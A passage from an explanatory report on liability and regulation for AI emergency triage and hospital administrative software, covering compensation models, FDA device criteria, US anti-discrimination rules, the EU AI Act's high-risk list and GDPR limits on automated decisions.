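Sharing can also mean that the hospital pays each family in proportion to the chance that the delay caused the death, which is called proportionate liability. In the earlier example, 25 of 100 delayed patients die, ten of them because of the delay. Under the usual rule, no family receives anything, because the chance is only 40% in each case. Under proportionate liability, all 25 families receive 40% of full compensation. The total equals ten full payments, which matches the harm the delay caused and gives the hospital a reason to prevent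 it. But the families of the 15 patients who would have died anyway also receive money, and the other ten families receive less than half of what they lost.

#### Liability for whoever controls the risk

The AMA wants accountability to fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. It argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patients when much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

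This principle encourages prevention, but responsibility for the same death can fall on different parties depending on how the error arose. If the model underrated the woman because its training data contained too few kidney infections, the maker was best placed to prevent the error. If the hospital had raised the cut-off to shorten the urgent queue, the hospital was best placed to prevent it. If the software had displayed a warning about her breathing and the nurse dismissed it, he had the last good chance to help her. Someone must still investigate which of these happened, so the records matter under this proposal too.

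Responsibility is easier to assign when triage is autonomous, because the maker and the hospital control the system between them. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, already carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries from its system. A triage company that wanted hospitals to remove the nurse could be asked to do the same.

#### Compensation without fault

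A no-fault scheme pays injured patients from a common fund, whether or not anyone was negligent. New Zealand has compensated accidental injuries this way since 1974, and largely bars people from suing over them. Berz suggests such schemes could suit areas where AI makes it impractical to prove who was responsible, though she thinks this would probably need legislation.

Under a no-fault scheme, the woman's family could receive money sooner, and the nurse could speak openly about what went wrong. But unless the scheme pays for every death after a wrong grade, its administrators still have to decide whether the delay killed her or she would have died of the infection anyway. The scheme also weakens the financial pressure on makers and hospitals to improve. It could restore some of that pressure by charging them according to how many dangerous errors their software makes, which would require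 them to count those errors.

| Approach | What the family must show | Who pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless care that caused the death | Usually the hospital | Proving causation |
| Strict product liability | A defect that caused the death | The maker | Defining a defect |
| Shared liability | That the parties together caused the death | The hospital and the maker | Dividing the cost |
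| Liability for control | Who could best have prevented the error | Whoever that was | Finding the source of the error |
| No-fault scheme | That the death is one the scheme covers | A common fund | Keeping pressure on hospitals and makers |

Of these, letting the family collect from the hospital and the hospital recover from the maker would be the easiest to introduce, because much of it can be done by contract. The hospital chose the tool, employs the nurse and holds the records, so it makes sense for the family to turn to it first. The maker would still have a reason to fix its model if the contract made it pay for the model's errors. A hospital that can't get such a clause would at least know, before it starts using the tool, that it is taking on the maker's risk as well as its own.

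## How regulators separate triage from administration

Regulators can act before anyone is harmed, whereas a lawsuit begins afterward. They can set what a maker has to show before selling software and what a hospital has to do when using it. American and European rules are both stricter for triage software than for software that books appointments or orders supplies. But the rules mostly depend on the software's purpose rather than on how many patients its mistakes could hurt, so some of the riskier administrative tools get little scrutiny.

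### What counts as a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the maker of a new device often needs the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists these exclusions, which include software for the administrative support of a health care facility and some software that helps clinicians make decisions.

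Decision support escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria in the law, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
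4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

#### A triage tool

Suppose a risk model takes a patient's age, complaint and one set of vital signs, and recommends triage level 4. The FDA doesn't generally regard routine vital signs from a single visit as a pattern, so the model meets the first criterion. It also meets the second, because symptoms and vital signs are medical information.

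Recommending a single triage level is a problem under the FDA's criteria for software exempt from its device rules. The criteria allow a list of options, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". If "only one option is clinically appropriate", the FDA won't enforce the device rules, provided the software meets the other criteria. Triage fits this exception awkwardly, because each patient can have only one level but experienced nurses often disagree about which.

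A maker could get around this by showing two possible triage levels with the reasons for each. The tool would still fail the independent review requirement. The FDA says software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet it, because a professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis". A triage nurse has a few minutes per patient, so the model is almost certainly a device.

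The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or a stroke from a patient's information and alerts a clinician, and an algorithm that indicates whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre. These are close to emergency department triage, but none of the FDA's examples is a tool that assigns triage levels there.

The FDA's enforcement also depends on urgency. It won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends one course of care for chronic low back pain, but it will if the pain comes from an injury or another emergency. Similarly, it will enforce them against software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours, but not against software that predicts longer-term risk.

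The FDA treats hourly readings of heart rate and oxygen saturation as a pattern, so software that used them to spot deteriorating patients in the waiting room would also fail the first criterion.

#### What changed in 2026

In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA held that software for urgent decisions did more than support clinicians or give them recommendations. Faruq and Deoras confirm that the agency has dropped this view, but still considers urgency when it judges whether a clinician can review the software's reasons. The agency's leniency towards software that gives a single recommendation is also new. Neither change helps triage software much, since clinicians must still be able to review its reasons independently.

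The FDA is concerned that urgency increases automation bias because there is too little "time for the user to adequately consider other information", and it cites a 2004 conference paper. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues supports this only in part, because time pressure made the experts' errors larger but not more frequent.

Lawyers disagree about whether urgency should count. The statute doesn't mention it, and requires only that the software be intended to let a professional review the basis for its recommendations. A maker could argue that a nurse can check "oxygen saturation 90%" against the monitor in seconds. The FDA answers that reasons are little use to someone with no time to consider them. In 2023 an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the agency to withdraw its 2022 guidance, arguing that it went beyond the statute.

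The 2026 text is also open to dispute. The FDA no longer considers urgency under the third criterion, but several of its examples still fail "Criterion 3 or 4" because they give a specific output and support urgent decisions, and the FDA doesn't separate the two reasons. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker can take a different view and risk enforcement. A hospital should ask any triage vendor whether the FDA has cleared the product and, if not, why the vendor thinks it isn't a device.

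#### A scheduling tool

A scheduling tool doesn't have to meet the four criteria, because the statute separately exempts administrative support, including appointment schedules and inventory management. A model that predicts missed appointments is therefore outside the FDA's control, even if the clinic uses it to double-book patients. Staffing software is probably exempt as well.

One product can have both administrative and triage functions. An AI phone agent does administrative work when it reschedules appointments. If it also advises callers about their symptoms, that function counts as a medical device, because the exemption for decision support covers only advice to health professionals. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk software for patients, but advice on whether a fever during chemotherapy can wait is unlikely to be low-risk.

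### The US rule against discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US hospitals. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it specifically to "patient care decision support tools". Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that hospitals must not discriminate through these tools and must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination. Those efforts have been required since May 2025.

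The rule covers flowcharts as well as AI, so it also applies when a nurse works through the Emergency Severity Index's four questions on paper. The duty to look for risks covers tools that use traits such as race or sex as inputs. A model that leaves race out could fall outside that duty and still favour White patients because they more often arrive by ambulance, as Zhang found in Boston. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

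Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* lists risk prediction and "healthcare operations" among the uses the rule covers. But the rule's specific duties apply only to tools that support clinical decisions, and HHS's explanation excludes patient scheduling, supply management and staffing. The overbooking software that made Black patients wait about 30% longer would therefore not be subject to those duties, though the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

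The rule is still in force, but its reach is less certain than in 2024. HHS (2026) gave notice in June that a federal court had struck down the parts that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. According to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*, the other provisions remain.

A bigger change followed in July, when HHS (2026) ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact is a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory purpose, and most biased software would cause harm this way. The change took effect immediately, without the usual public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

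The July rule amended the Title VI regulations but left the rule on decision support tools unchanged. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, however, so it is unclear whether HHS would still act against a hospital whose software under-triaged Black patients without anyone intending it. Title VI doesn't cover sex or age, so the change has no direct effect on a model that underestimates the urgency of chest pain in women.

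### The European Union's high-risk list

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates emergency calls or prioritises the dispatch of police, fire and medical crews. The same entry ends with "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", but it is poorly worded. Read literally, it covers the dispatch of triage systems rather than the systems themselves.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments among its examples of high-risk AI. The Commission put the draft out for consultation in May, and there seems to be no final version yet.

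The Act imposes duties on the use of high-risk AI systems but doesn't ban them, so it doesn't require hospitals to keep AI out of triage or to start with administration.

#### Human approval doesn't change the category

In the United States, a tool can fall outside device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", so a triage tool that only advises the nurse is high-risk, just as an autonomous one is.

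Makers can claim an exemption for software that does narrow procedural or preparatory work. The Commission doesn't regard a specific recommendation about a case as preparatory, and the exemption never covers software that profiles people, for example by evaluating their health. Wong and Wong's silent checker, which alerts a senior nurse when its assessment differs from the assigned grade, would probably be high-risk for both reasons. Software that only displayed a patient's warfarin prescription, without assessing urgency, might qualify. The exemption doesn't cover AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

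#### Duties and dates

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended this year. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, check the training data for likely biases, test its accuracy and document how it works. The maker must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

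The Act requires the hospital to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who isn't allowed to change the software's grade, or doesn't have time to, would not meet that standard. But the Act doesn't require a nurse to approve every grade, so a hospital could in principle run autonomous triage under a supervisor who can step in.

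These duties don't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

Triage software could have to comply in either 2027 or 2028. A model that uses symptoms and vital signs to guide care is probably a medical device in Europe, and if it needs an outside assessment as a device, the Commission's draft puts it in the group that must comply in 2028. Software that only orders the queue by the nurse's grade and arrival time may not be a device, in which case it would have to comply in 2027.

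The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, which set out how makers can comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that they have published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

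#### Scheduling, beds and nurses

The Commission's draft excludes appointment scheduling from the triage entry because it doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies. It also excludes software that estimates healing times for bed management. Hospital supplies aren't on the list. But the Commission classes software that rations home-care hours for a public authority as high-risk, so deciding who gets a scarce service can be high-risk even when nobody's life is in immediate danger.

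Staffing software is administrative but can still be high-risk, because the AI Act's list of high-risk areas includes employment. AI in this area is high-risk if it assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, evaluates their performance, or makes decisions affecting the terms of their work. One of the Commission's examples is a scheduler that gives workers better or worse shifts depending on their punctuality, ratings and past refusals. An app that ranked nurses by how often they accept shifts would be high-risk for the same reason. The Commission also counts refusing a leave request as a decision about the terms of work, so a rota system that refused leave could be high-risk too.

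A rota that relies only on availability and professional qualifications falls outside the employment entry. A forecast of how many nurses a ward will need also seems to fall outside it, because the forecast doesn't evaluate any individual nurse. The employment rules protect workers from unfair treatment but don't address the danger to patients when software leaves a ward short-staffed.

| Use of software | FDA device | US rule on decision support tools | High-risk in the EU |
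|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a triage level | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| Booking appointments | No | No | Usually not |
| Forecasting bed demand | Probably not | Only if it guides patient care | No |
| Forecasting how many nurses a ward needs | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| Choosing nurses for shifts by past behaviour | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Ordering supplies | No | No | No |

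### Data protection and autonomous triage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts autonomous triage more directly than the AI Act does, and it already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A triage level can determine whether someone waits ten minutes or four hours, so its effects are very likely significant enough to meet that condition.

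The exceptions are narrow for health data. The hospital needs safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Some patients can't consent at the triage desk, so a European hospital would probably need specific legislation before it could use software to grade every arrival.

A triage grade might legally count as the software's decision even if a nurse approves it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to triage grades that nurses accept by default. A hospital could defend itself with records of nurses examining patients and changing grades, but its defence would be weaker if nurses had accepted 9,990 of the last 10,000 grades.

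Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025 but kept tight limits on significant automated decisions based on health data. Those limits could apply to the NHS App if its triage tool sends people to self-care before a clinician has looked at their answers.

### Complaints from makers and from advocates

Device makers object to having to meet two sets of European rules on the same risks. Both the medical device law and the AI Act require risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. EU legislators partly agreed, and under the 2026 amendments a maker covered by both laws follows the device law's assessment procedure. The Commission can also limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, but it must identify those cases first.

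Less duplication between the device rules and the AI Act could benefit patients if makers spent the saved effort on testing. But the device rules focus on whether the product is safe, while the AI Act also sets requirements for hospitals on who must oversee the software and what training they need.

Consumer and digital-rights groups opposed Europe's postponement. Triage software that is a medical device still has to meet the device law during the delay. The delay weakens oversight by hospitals more, because their duties to train and empower the people who oversee the software now start a year or more later. The amendments also softened a separate duty on organisations that use AI, which once had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

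In the United States, advocates complain mainly about discrimination. In the National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, senior attorney Dylan Nicole de Kervor says that ending disparate-impact protection "removes a critical safeguard against systemic discrimination". The statement is about a Justice Department rule, but the objection applies equally to the similar rule from HHS, which presents its change as restoring equal protection for everyone.

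The objection is particularly strong for triage software. A family would rarely find evidence that a maker or hospital meant to disadvantage anyone, but comparing under-triage rates by race could reveal the harm within months. Hospitals can still make that comparison, but they now have less reason to fear HHS action if they don't.
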